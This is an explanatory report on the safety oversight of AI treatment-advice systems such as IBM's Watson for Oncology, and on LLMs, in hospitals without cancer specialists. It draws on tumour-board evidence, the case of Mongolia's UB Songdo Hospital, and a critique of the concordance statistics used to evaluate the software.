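# Safety oversight of AI treatment advice in hospitals without specialists

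## What specialist review of a treatment recommendation consists of

A treatment advice system is software that recommends a treatment for an individual patient to the clinician in charge. The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries used for cancer patients in the 2010s. More recently, clinicians have sought the same kind of advice from large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and answer free-form questions. The clinician may normally reject the advice, so safety depends heavily on whether that clinician can recognise bad advice. Specialist review is a check by a clinician who can recognise it, someone trained in the disease who could have reached a decision without the software. Many hospitals have no such clinician, and some of them turn to treatment advice systems for that reason.

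### From biopsy to drug order

Suppose a woman of fifty comes to a district hospital with a lump in her breast. The hospital has a general physician and a general surgeon but no oncologist (cancer specialist). The lump could be a breast cancer, a lymphoma, a benign growth or an infection, and each calls for different treatment. The surgeon takes a sample with a needle and sends it to a pathologist, who may work in another city. Some weeks later the pathologist reports an invasive cancer and gives its grade (how abnormal the cells look) and the results for two kinds of marker. Hormone receptors indicate whether hormone-blocking drugs are likely to work, and a protein called HER2 indicates whether drugs aimed at that protein might. The physician still has to establish the stage, meaning the size of the tumour, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and whether it has spread to other organs.

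Someone has to decide whether to start with surgery or with drugs to shrink the tumour, whether she needs chemotherapy and, if she does, which combination and how many cycles. Some common breast cancer drugs can weaken the heart, so her cardiac history matters. Time is also limited. The World Health Organization's breast cancer targets, as ICCP Portal (2023) summarised them, are a diagnosis within 60 days of the first visit and treatment within three months. The physician now enters her age, stage and markers into a treatment advice system, which returns a named regimen (a set combination of drugs, doses and dates). The physician then decides whether to sign the order.

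For what ought to happen around that signature, a detailed source is ASCO's *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), which the American Society of Clinical Oncology wrote with the Oncology Nursing Society. Before the first dose of a new regimen the patient's record should hold nine things:

- confirmation of the diagnosis by pathology
- the stage or current status of the cancer
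- a full history and physical examination
- allergies and past hypersensitivity reactions
- an assessment of how well the patient understands the disease and the plan
- the plan itself, with drugs, doses, duration and goals
- a schedule for monitoring
- financial and practical barriers to getting the drugs
- informed consent

Staff then make four separate checks: the order and the dose calculation before preparing the drug, the vials and volumes as they prepare it, the finished product before giving it, and the patient's identity and the pump settings at the bedside. These checks are good defences against a tenfold overdose or a swapped bag, but they mostly compare the drug with the order. If the order names the wrong regimen for the tumour, the patient will receive that regimen even when staff do all four checks correctly.

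Other provisions in the standards guard against a wrong choice of treatment. Only licensed practitioners whom the organisation has judged qualified may sign an order. The organisation also defines its standard regimens for each diagnosis, and an order that departs from them needs a supporting reference, a second practitioner's authorisation, or both. A hospital with one general physician may have nobody who is meaningfully qualified to sign, and no second practitioner to authorise a departure. A standard regimen ordered for the wrong stage of disease might not count as a departure.

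### What the reviewer checks

An oncologist reviewing the software's recommendation must settle five things. The last column below is based on what general medical training covers, and individual physicians will differ.

| Check | What it takes | Can a general physician make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diagnosis and stage are right | Re-reading slides and scans, and knowing which missing test could change the answer | In small part: the physician can confirm that a report exists and belongs to this patient |
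| Whether the recommendation fits the evidence | Knowing the trials and guidelines for this tumour at this stage, and where this patient differs from the trial patients | Mostly no, though the physician can look up a guideline |
| Whether other illnesses or drugs make it dangerous | History, examination and blood tests, plus experience of the drug's toxicity | Largely yes for well-known hazards, less so for unfamiliar drugs |
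| Whether the patient can get the drug and pay for it | Knowledge of the pharmacy, the insurer and the journey to hospital | Yes, often better than a distant specialist |
| What the patient wants | A conversation about aims, side effects and alternatives | Yes, provided the physician knows what the alternatives are |

The best evidence on how much the first two checks matter comes from tumour boards, meetings at which cancer specialists from several disciplines agree on a patient's treatment. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* (Di Pilla, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 studies of them. In an American study of 149 patients, specialists who re-examined the existing material changed the reading of the imaging for 67 and of the pathology for 43, and the board recommended a change in surgical management for 77. In another study, of 70 patients who had sought a second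 opinion, the board asked for further imaging or biopsies for 43 and found a previously undiagnosed metastasis (a spread of the cancer to another part of the body) in 16. Cancer that has spread is usually treated quite differently, so a treatment advice system given the original stage of those 16 patients could have recommended the correct treatment for that stage but the wrong one for the patient.

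These rates don't transfer directly to other hospitals. People who seek a second opinion are probably not typical, and at a university hospital in Beirut the tumor board changed the diagnosis in only 2.7% of breast cases. Boards seem to change treatment plans more often than diagnoses. In *Global Practice and Efficiency of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, an international ASCO survey, doctors rated the treatment plan as what boards changed most often in breast and colorectal cancer, ahead of the pathology reading and the stage.

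Whether a recommendation fits the evidence is easier to check, because some decisions have a recognised right answer. One study in the review by Di Pilla and colleagues covered 61,039 older American women with early breast cancer. Those who had multidisciplinary care were more likely to receive hormone therapy for hormone-sensitive tumours, chemotherapy for tumours without hormone receptors, and radiation after breast-conserving surgery. Responding to a patient's wishes can also require specialist knowledge. A British team reviewed 151 requests for preventive removal of a breast and declined about a third of them because, after discussion between the disciplines, it could not justify the operation. A generalist could have recorded each request accurately without being able to tell which ones the evidence supported.

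It is less certain whether this checking saves lives. Di Pilla and colleagues pooled three studies and found that breast cancer mortality was 14% lower among patients whose care involved a tumour board. None of the three was a randomised trial, so the patients who reached a board may have differed from those who didn't, and the Australian study found no significant difference in mortality. The study closest to the setting of the woman with the lump compared 98 patients from before a hospital in Mozambique set up a board with 107 from after. Among women with early disease, the hazard of death fell by about half (hazard ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). Women with metastatic disease saw no benefit, and the interval for the whole group (0.49 to 1.19) is compatible with no effect. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the board's effect from that of anything else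 that improved at the hospital in those years.

Specialist review can include choosing the treatment as well as checking a recommendation. *Multidisciplinary approach to cancer care in Rwanda* (Niyibizi, Muhizi and colleagues, 2023) covers tumour boards at four referral hospitals from March 2021 to June 2022. Clinicians brought 202 cases to the boards for advice on treatment, 81 of them without a plan. The boards changed the plan in 30 of the other 121. For a large share of patients, the specialists were therefore making the decision, and a hospital without them lacks people to form plans as well as to check them. A treatment advice system can supply a plan in such a hospital, but nobody takes over checking it.

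### Kinds of software

Treatment advice systems are a type of clinical decision support (CDS), a legal and technical category that covers any software that informs a clinician's decisions. Some CDS reads images and marks findings such as a suspicious area on a mammogram. Some retrieves literature for the clinician to interpret. A treatment advice system recommends a specific treatment, which is harder to check. A radiologist can look at the same mammogram and a physician can read the retrieved paper, but a recommended regimen depends on a diagnosis, a stage, a body of trials and assumptions about the patient, any of which could be wrong.

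The systems also differ in how they are built. In a hand-built system, experts write down rules or protocols, the clinician fills in fields, and the software applies the rules. The same entries always give the same answer, and an expert can trace a wrong answer to the faulty rule. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial report from Kenya, that rule-based tools in poorer countries have improved adherence to protocols, but that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinic routine have limited their effect. Watson for Oncology, which specialists at a New York cancer centre helped to train, combined machine learning with a good deal of this kind of manual work by experts.

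An LLM can work from a clinician's ordinary notes, even untidy ones, and replies in prose. It can adapt to details that no rule-writer foresaw. But most of its training data comes from health systems in rich countries, so its advice may fit local diseases, record-keeping and drug supplies poorly. It can also state falsehoods fluently. A rule-based tool usually gives no advice on a case outside its rules, which alerts the user, whereas an LLM will generally answer anyway. Developers can choose when in the consultation the advice appears. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two Nigerian clinics where the health worker drafted a care plan before the LLM commented on it, so the worker had committed to a view before seeing the LLM's comments.

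### Who decides, and who is within reach

At a large cancer centre, a specialist decides on the treatment and uses the software for a second opinion. When the software is wrong, the specialist already has their own answer to compare with its recommendation.

In many other hospitals, the decision falls to a non-specialist clinician (a general doctor, clinical officer or health worker without advanced training in the disease) who can reach a specialist. Two of the four Rwandan hospitals had no oncologist on site, so oncologists led the weekly meetings by video after the local pathologist and radiologist had reviewed the slides and scans with the clinicians concerned. At one of the Nigerian clinics, in the city of Kano, a physician was always available by telemedicine. Such access is often partial. In *Implementation of a Breast Cancer Specific Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*, Joo, Kirahi and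 colleagues (2022) counted 131 women diagnosed with breast cancer over about a year and a half at a medical centre in Mwanza, Tanzania. The new board discussed 84 of them, and 72 received a treatment plan. A board that meets every two weeks also cannot help with decisions that must be made the same day.

The oversight problem is most serious in hospitals and clinics where a non-specialist decides and no specialist is within reach. As the table above shows, the non-specialist can check allergies, other illnesses, cost and consent fairly well, but can do little to check whether the stage is right or the regimen fits it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, may weaken even these checks.

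### Who treats patients where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Other health workers provide much of the care. In Kenya, clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, often deliver primary care and frequently make difficult diagnostic and treatment decisions with no senior colleague to consult.

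Nigeria's community health extension workers also train for three years, but with an emphasis on outreach, prevention, basic care, maternal health and referral. A nurse or a medical officer (a full physician) generally supervises them. Abaluck and colleagues note that in rural and underserved areas, the extension worker may be the main provider. The patients in their study needed care beyond the workers' intended scope, and the workers said they would ordinarily have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The specialist these cadres lack is often an ordinary physician, and at an outpost without one, the extension worker either treats the patient or sends her on a long journey.

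Oncologists are far scarcer. *Disparities in Global Oncology Workforce Have Consequences for Cancer Care* (Targeted Oncology, 2025) reports a worldwide count that the American oncologist David Benjamin presented at a European cancer congress in October 2025. He and his co-authors estimate that the world has about 83,000 medical oncologists, the doctors who treat cancer with drugs. Some 30,400 work in high-income countries, 46,140 in upper-middle-income countries, 6,370 in lower-middle-income countries and 70 in low-income countries. That is one oncologist for every 256 new cancer cases a year in the richest group and one for every 7,160 in the poorest.

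The count is rough because some national figures rest on expert opinion and some had not been updated in more than five years. A tally of medical oncologists could also miss people who are qualified to judge a chemotherapy order, since clinical oncologists in Nigeria and the United Kingdom give both radiotherapy and drugs (*The path to becoming a clinical or radiation oncologist in Nigeria*). Even a generous correction would leave a very wide gap. Hospitals that do employ an oncologist may find that the oncologist does not have time to review treatment recommendations. In *Delivery of Global Cancer Care*, an earlier survey of 1,115 doctors who prescribe chemotherapy, the median respondent in low- and lower-middle-income countries saw 425 new patients a year, compared with 175 in high-income countries.

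Rich countries also have hospitals without oncologists. *Mapping the oncology workforce crisis* (Oncologia Brasil, 2025) cites an ASCO analysis which found that more than half of US counties have no oncologist. But an American generalist can usually phone a specialist, and the patient can often travel to see one.

Radiologists and pathologists, who produce the findings that any treatment recommendation depends on, are also in short supply. *Cancer workforce*, a June 2026 commission report for *The Lancet Oncology* by Hricak, Ward and colleagues, projects a worldwide shortfall of 16 million radiology and pathology specialists by 2050, with Africa and Asia worst off. It estimates that in parts of Africa more than 60% of cancers already go undiagnosed. The woman with the breast lump needs a pathologist to examine her biopsy before she needs an oncologist, and a treatment advice system cannot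 do that examination.

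## Watson for Oncology and the hospital with no oncologists

IBM developed Watson for Oncology under a 2012 agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose specialists trained the system, and began selling it in Asia a few years later. Healthcare Dive reported that by mid-2018 IBM claimed the system had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. IBM has since discontinued it, according to Advisory Board (2021). Most published accounts of its use come from hospitals with their own oncologists. UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, had no oncologists on staff, and its doctors reportedly followed the system's advice almost every time.

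### How the system produced its advice

Much of what is publicly known about the system comes from a September 2017 investigation by STAT, an American medical news outlet. Scientific American's reprint, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, misprints the year as 2016. The reporters found that the recommendations came entirely from physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering. For each type of cancer, these physicians decided what patient information the software needed and which treatment it should then recommend.

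The reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers sat across the table from three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. The oncologists had to colour-code the treatments for each clinical situation: green for the recommended option, orange for alternatives and red for treatments they advised against. One situation was a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not improve their survival. The group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist pointed out that they lacked evidence and questioned whether anything should be green without it, but the software required an answer and they went on assigning colours. A doctor in another country would presumably see the same green for a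 judgement like this as for a treatment backed by several large trials.

The trainers reinforced these choices with practice cases, many of them "synthetic", meaning that doctors had made up the patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that, as of July 2017, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, with one or two doctors training the system for each cancer type. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with historical patients in 2014, but that IBM found synthetic cases more suitable. Old records reflect old standards of care, and invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments. These are reasonable grounds for using synthetic cases to teach the software current practice. But the training did not use patients' outcomes, so the software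 learned which treatments a few doctors preferred and had no information on whether patients who received them lived longer.

Hospital staff either linked Watson for Oncology to their electronic records or typed in the patient's details. A nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida spent about 90 minutes a week entering data, then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, 2022) reviewed doctors' experience in several countries. At Manipal Hospital in India, collecting and entering the data for a patient whose cancer had not spread took 20 minutes on average, falling to 12 after about ten cases. The software then took a median of 40 seconds to return its options. IBM said that the system could extract text from patient records but that a clinician had to verify the extracted text.

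Scientific American's *Can a Supercomputer Suggest the Best Cancer Treatment?* described how the options appeared in their three colours and a doctor could click on one to see the medical studies said to support it. The software's recommendation came from its training rather than from those studies. A search of the literature, part of which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected, supplied the studies as background, so a study could be sound but have little to do with the patient.

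Some users and sellers misunderstood this. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter said he described the system to patients as a worldwide consultation. When STAT asked Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, whether relying on one hospital created a bias, she said the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Kim (2018) wrote in *AI and Healthcare* that the software searched thousands of cancer patients' medical records. Kim was a manager at Bumrungrad, the Bangkok hospital whose parent company controlled UB Songdo. A generalist who believes a recommendation summarises thousands of patients' experience has more reason to defer to it than one who knows it came from one or two doctors in New York.

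Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, did not deny the bias. He argued that the center's long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who had seen few cases of a rare cancer should be able to draw on it. A New York specialist's preference could well be better than a guess by a physician with no cancer training. But the specialist had never seen the patient, so the physician would have to notice if the preferred treatment didn't suit her.

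The preference could also be out of date. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, told STAT that the system had been a struggle to update. Treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation, but the trainers could not update the software that fast because they had to add both the literature and new cases. According to a later report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Dark Daily, Watson could not draw insights from breaking news in the medical literature on its own. By September 2017, after nearly six years of work, the trainers had covered seven types of cancer. An oncologist who had been at the conference would know that the lung cancer advice was old, but a general physician might not find out for months.

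### UB Songdo Hospital

Bumrungrad bought a controlling interest in UB Songdo in 2014. Bumrungrad (2014) described it as a leading private hospital, led by one of Mongolia's top cardiac surgeons, with 98 beds, diagnostic imaging and 60 doctors who covered the major medical specialties. The company hoped to send more of UB Songdo's complicated cases to Bangkok.

Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok adopted Watson for Oncology early, and the company called itself the first adopter in its *CEO Message*. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme there, told STAT about efforts to adapt the system to local practice. For example, the hospital's oncologists followed Japanese rather than American guidelines for stomach cancer. They saw little point in teaching the software their own treatments only to have it recommend them back.

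Chen said the modified system was far more useful at UB Songdo, which had no oncology specialists. Doctors there followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. He said patients who would otherwise have seen generalists with little or no cancer training were now getting top-level expertise, which he called "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about."

This seems to be the only public account of the system's use at UB Songdo. It doesn't give the number of patients, their cancers or their outcomes, and it quotes nobody from Ulaanbaatar. No outcome data appear to be available elsewhere. Kim's progress report, published nine months after Chen's remarks, covers the system's expansion beyond Thailand but doesn't mention Mongolia.

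Chen also had reasons to give a favourable account. He ran the programme, and his company was the hospital's majority owner. Bumrungrad's *Group Structure* names Seoul Seniors Towers as the owner and operator of UB Songdo, and Bumrungrad's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) puts outside investors' share of that firm at 49%. The Mongolian firm's revenue of about 202 million baht was roughly 1% of the group's, so Bumrungrad had little money at stake, and Chen's professional interest in the programme may have mattered more. These interests don't make his figures false, but nobody independent has confirmed them.

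His claim about what would otherwise have happened to the patients is also questionable. Mongolia's national cancer center is in the same city. MDWiki's *National Cancer Center of Mongolia* traces it to a 1961 radiotherapy hospital, and the hospital directory VFMatch lists medical oncology among the center's services and places it about a kilometre from UB Songdo. Some of the patients could presumably have gone there. UB Songdo's doctors could also have telephoned an oncologist there or in Bangkok, and if they routinely did, the patients had specialist review. Chen's account doesn't mention any such arrangement.

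Adherence of nearly 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how the hospital counted it. The software usually offered more than one option, and a doctor who picked an orange treatment over a green one might or might not have counted as following the advice. High adherence was good for patients if the advice was excellent, but doctors who had no means of judging the advice would also have followed nearly all of it, so the figure can't show whether the advice was good.

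Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was one of IBM's deputy health chiefs until August 2017, told STAT that he did not think any computing system was ready for use in cancer care without "a measure of expert human oversight". As far as anyone has reported, UB Songdo was using Watson without such oversight. In *Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?*, a Becker's Hospital Review interview from his time at IBM, Norden had said that tools like Watson could have even more impact among generalists than among subspecialists. But his example of a generalist was a general medical oncologist in Mexico who saw many kinds of cancer. Such a doctor can't keep up with every field but can still judge a chemotherapy order.

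In *Addressing Barriers in Health Equity in Cancer with Technology*, IBM's chief health officer, Rhee (2018), argued that where oncologists were scarce, Watson could spread the knowledge of specialists in places like New York to community doctors who had to treat a wide range of cancers. Rhee described the software as a tool to assist clinicians, but did not explain how a clinician without cancer training would recognise bad advice.

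### Hospitals where oncologists could disagree

Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea* reports that Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea has about 1,400 beds. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon there, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached her lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had reached the nodes. The study Watson displayed in support showed that the taxane worked, but in patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. The software could not explain why it had chosen the drug for such a patient.

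The taxane was not necessarily a mistake, since oncologists give these drugs to some patients with clear nodes and a high risk of recurrence. But Kang could see that the study didn't support the recommendation, and he could fall back on his usual treatment. To do the same, a general physician would need to know that lymph node involvement affects the choice of drug and check which patients the study had enrolled. Someone who skipped that check would see a recommended drug and a genuine study in which it had worked, so the display of evidence could make an unsuitable recommendation look better supported than it was.

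At Manipal, a group of specialists reviewed disagreements with Watson. Targeted Oncology's *Computer Program Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* describes weekly meetings of 12 to 15 oncologists. When the tumour board disagreed with Watson about a breast cancer case, it looked at the case again and changed its own decision 63% of the time. Emani's review reports that a multidisciplinary team in India changed its recommendation in 136 of 1,000 cases of breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer. In 55% of those cases Watson had supplied recent evidence on newer treatments, and in 30% it had supplied new information related to genes or other patient characteristics. For the remaining 15% the team cited evolving clinical experience.

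These changes suggest that the system could be useful to specialists, who sometimes learned about a treatment they had missed. Rhee reported a smaller effect in a study of 1,997 breast cancer cases, where seeing Watson's advice led doctors to change the treatment in 106, or 5%. Among those 106, the share treated according to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. The board at Manipal could also keep its own plan when it found the software's reasons weak. At UB Songdo, nobody on the staff had the training to tell useful advice based on newer evidence from mistakes.

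Elsewhere, too, doctors rejected or adjusted advice for local reasons:

- In China, Watson recommended immunotherapy drugs without taking account of whether the national regulator had approved them. Doctors there also chose chemotherapy over recommended drugs that patients couldn't afford.
- Mexican oncologists departed from its advice because of cost and because it didn't follow Mexican guidelines.
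- In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.
- A hospital leader in Taiwan told STAT that his oncologists would have to adjust its recommendations, because his patients often received lower doses to limit side effects.

A generalist can handle most questions of supply and cost, but lowering a dose is harder, because the doctor must judge how much benefit the patient may lose for fewer side effects. The general physician in Ulaanbaatar also needs a substitute when the recommended drug is unavailable. Watson's orange options might include one, but choosing between them takes some of the knowledge the hospital lacked.

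Doctors who used the system often liked it. Emani describes a Chinese survey of 51 oncologists in which 86.3% approved of Watson's quality. The oncologists gave it 8.1 out of 10 for medical education, 7.0 as a source of second opinions and 6.4 for decision support, the lowest score of the uses listed. If Chen was right, decision support was the main use at UB Songdo. Six of the seven oncologists in a Brazilian study thought the information was relevant and led to action. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's options. The doctor in charge of the programme said this made it easier for junior doctors to challenge senior ones.

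Several groups thought that less experienced doctors would benefit most. The Mexican oncologists, who had tried the system on 100 cases, suggested it could be especially valuable to trainees and to clinics without enough subspecialists. In Taipei, students who used Watson did better on a colon cancer assessment than more experienced peers who searched for information in traditional ways. That result shows that the software can help someone learn about colon cancer, but not that the students could have recognised a wrong recommendation for a patient.

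The studies also leave out the most relevant users. Emani's review covers oncologists, tumour boards, junior physicians and students, but describes no study of general doctors treating cancer patients on their own. IBM's health division funded the review and employed two of its authors when they submitted it. OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology* describes a 2019 Beijing study in which patients reported more confidence in their doctors and more willingness to follow the suggested treatment when Watson was part of the consultation. The researchers did not measure whether the patients had better medical outcomes. Added confidence helps if the treatment is right, but it also makes a patient less likely to question a wrong one, and at a hospital without oncologists her questions might be one of the few remaining checks.

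### The internal slides of 2017

In June and July 2017, shortly before he left IBM, Norden gave two presentations on the product's problems. The presentations circulated widely among the managers of the company's health division. STAT obtained portions of the slides and reported on them in July 2018. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

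Norden traced the problems largely to how Watson was trained. Nobody had consulted a statistician about the number of cases, and the recommendations depended on a few doctors' expertise. Some recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body that oncologists often consult, and some reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". He also warned that the existing studies of agreement between Watson and oncologists were designed in a way that made negative findings unlikely. But he advised against running a rigorous study at that point, because IBM was already selling the system and the results could embarrass the company or damage its business.

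The example that drew most attention was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that carried a prominent warning that it could cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding.

Customers had complained as well. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM, with an expletive, that the product was worthless. The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that it would improve, but "we can't use it for most cases". Jupiter's staff had been much kinder about it in front of STAT's reporters that June. One of its oncologists called a recommendation fine but said it had told him nothing new. Jupiter's oncologists could ignore poor advice, but a hospital without oncologists might have kept using the system for the same kinds of cases.

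The bleeding man was probably not a real patient, but the evidence is thin. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT it believed that the recommendation was part of IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. But the cancer center was describing another organisation's test, and IBM's published reply to STAT did not address the point. The center's statement also covered only this lung cancer case. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* extended it to all the unsafe recommendations in the slides, which goes beyond what STAT reported. The origin of the other examples is not publicly known.

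IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to customers and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the previous year that added national guidelines for cancers including colon and liver. According to HealthExec, it also said that STAT had given an out-of-date picture of the system. Some of the faults may well have been fixed by 2018. Norden had proposed basing the recommendations on standard guidelines adapted to each country, and the new releases seem to do some of this. STAT could not establish whether IBM had adopted his proposals.

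Memorial Sloan Kettering said the criticism showed how robust the development process was. It said that Watson provided safe treatment options, but that decisions required the treating physician's judgement and that the tool was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK". This reply may be adequate for a hospital like Jupiter, but the treating physician at UB Songdo had no cancer training, so part of the safeguard MSK relied on was missing.

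A general physician might still have caught the bevacizumab error. The man's bleeding would be obvious, and anyone who read the drug's label would find the warning. Kang's taxane is a harder case, because a doctor could not learn from any label that the study shown on the screen had enrolled a different kind of patient.

### Harm that nobody could recognise

STAT wrote that the documents did not mention any actual harm to patients. Other outlets made stronger claims. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote in Fortune that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive said STAT had found that no patients had died as a result of the advice. STAT had seen only portions of two slide decks, and neither STAT nor IBM is known to have traced patients to find out whether any were harmed.

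A harm appears in slides like these only if a doctor notices that a patient did badly, suspects the treatment, knows that another would have been better and tells IBM. An oncologist can do all of this. A general physician will usually notice that the patient did badly, but may not suspect the treatment, because many people with cancer do badly on the correct treatment too.

Suppose that Watson recommends the wrong regimen for 5 of every 100 patients at two hospitals, only one of which has oncologists. The oncologists recognise four of the five errors, change the treatment and complain to IBM. At the other hospital, all five patients receive the wrong drugs and nobody complains. If IBM judged safety by complaints alone, the hospital without oncologists would look safer, even though five of its patients received the wrong drugs and only one did at the other hospital.

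Counting deaths at the hospital wouldn't help much either. If the right regimen cures 80% of such patients and the wrong one 65%, five wrong treatments cause less than one extra death on average. The doctors couldn't distinguish that death from the ones they expected.

If Watson had often caused sudden deaths from drug reactions, general physicians would probably have noticed, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it didn't. A doctor might blame a fatal haemorrhage on the lung cancer, though, since the cancer can itself cause bleeding. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against harm to patients who received too little treatment, or an older regimen, and whose cancer came back two years later.

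Watson may also have helped UB Songdo's patients get better treatment than the hospital's doctors would have chosen alone, and Chen evidently believed it did. An oncologist could have tested part of this by reviewing a sample of the hospital's records, including the biopsies and scans, and noting which recommendations were wrong. Bumrungrad employed oncologists in Bangkok who knew the software. If they ever did such a review, Bumrungrad doesn't appear to have published it.

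## Why agreement with specialists does not show that advice is safe

Researchers at hospitals with oncologists tested Watson's advice many times. Most of these tests measured concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches the specialists' choice. The researchers entered patients' details into the software and compared its output with the treatment that an oncologist or tumour board had chosen. Scientific American reported concordance of about 33% in an unpublished Danish test and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere. The Danish hospital decided not to buy the system after its test.

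A 90% rate of agreement with specialists does not show that doctors in a hospital without oncologists can safely follow the software. Much of the variation in reported rates comes from how researchers counted agreement, and even a high rate does not measure how serious the disagreements were.

### How counting rules change the result

In four papers, Watson's rate of agreement with specialists rose steeply when researchers counted matches with its orange options (the alternatives "for consideration") as well as its green ones. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson's chemotherapy options with the tumour board's choice for 69 patients at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) did the same for 65 patients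 with advanced stomach cancer at the same hospital. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studied lung cancer at a large teaching hospital in Hunan province. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled these three studies with six others.

| Study | Cancer and country | Green only | Green or orange |
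|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Colorectal, South Korea | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Stomach, South Korea | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Lung, China | 42.3% | 65.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Several, pooled | 52.7% (nine studies) | 81.5% (eight studies) |

The looser rule suits an oncologist, who can choose the best of the options. A general physician is more likely to order whatever is marked green. By the stricter count, a physician who did so would have given the specialists' choice to fewer than half of the patients in each of the three single-hospital studies. Comparing hospitals also requires knowing which rule each one used. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai, close to the looser Korean figure for the same disease and about double the stricter one.

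Concordance rates also depend on how researchers count patients the software can't handle. Of the 182 lung cancer patients in the Hunan study, Watson returned no recommendation for 33, including 14 whose cancer had progressed after targeted drugs. Liu and colleagues calculated concordance among the other 149. Counting the 33 as mismatches would have lowered the looser rate from 65.8% to 53.8% and the stricter one from 42.3% to 34.6%. A missing recommendation is less dangerous than a wrong one, because the doctor knows to look elsewhere. But a hospital that plans to depend on the software needs to know that it may get no advice for nearly one patient in five.

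Specialists who see the software's answer before settling on their own tend to agree with it more often. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, includes a study of OncoDoc2, a guideline-based system for breast cancer. Specialists' decisions matched the system's advice in 72.9% of cases when they worked without it and in 93.4% when they used it. The advice may have reminded them of good options they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to it, and the percentages don't show which. Choi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the tumour board decided before seeing Watson's options. They say in one place that it had already made its recommendations, and in another that it made the final decision with reference to those options. Seven of the nine studies in the meta-analysis used no blinding or didn't describe any. Zhou and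 colleagues thought this would not affect the results, but the OncoDoc2 figures give some reason to doubt that.

The agreement rate also depends on how finely researchers divide the treatments. *Artificial intelligence and lung cancer treatment decision* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's green options with a tumour board's decisions on 405 patients at another South Korean hospital and found 92.4% agreement. In non-small cell lung cancer, the more common form, agreement was 80.8% at stage III and 100% at stage IV. But the researchers sorted all treatments into just four groups: surgery, radiotherapy, chemoradiation (radiotherapy combined with chemotherapy), and medical treatment, which covered every kind of drug. Perfect agreement at stage IV therefore means that Watson and the board both chose drugs. They may have chosen different ones, and the choice of drug is usually the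 main decision at that stage. The researchers explained that Watson offered so many regimens at once, and the regimens changed so quickly, that they couldn't tell whether Watson's choices matched the board's.

With only a few broad groups, two parties will often agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

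Chance agreement is the agreement expected from how often each party picks each treatment. For small cell lung cancer that had not spread widely, Watson and the board agreed in 84.6% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.435. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 73%. When most patients with a disease get the same type of treatment, a system can score well by recommending it to everyone, including the few who need something else.

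### Guidelines, drugs and insurance

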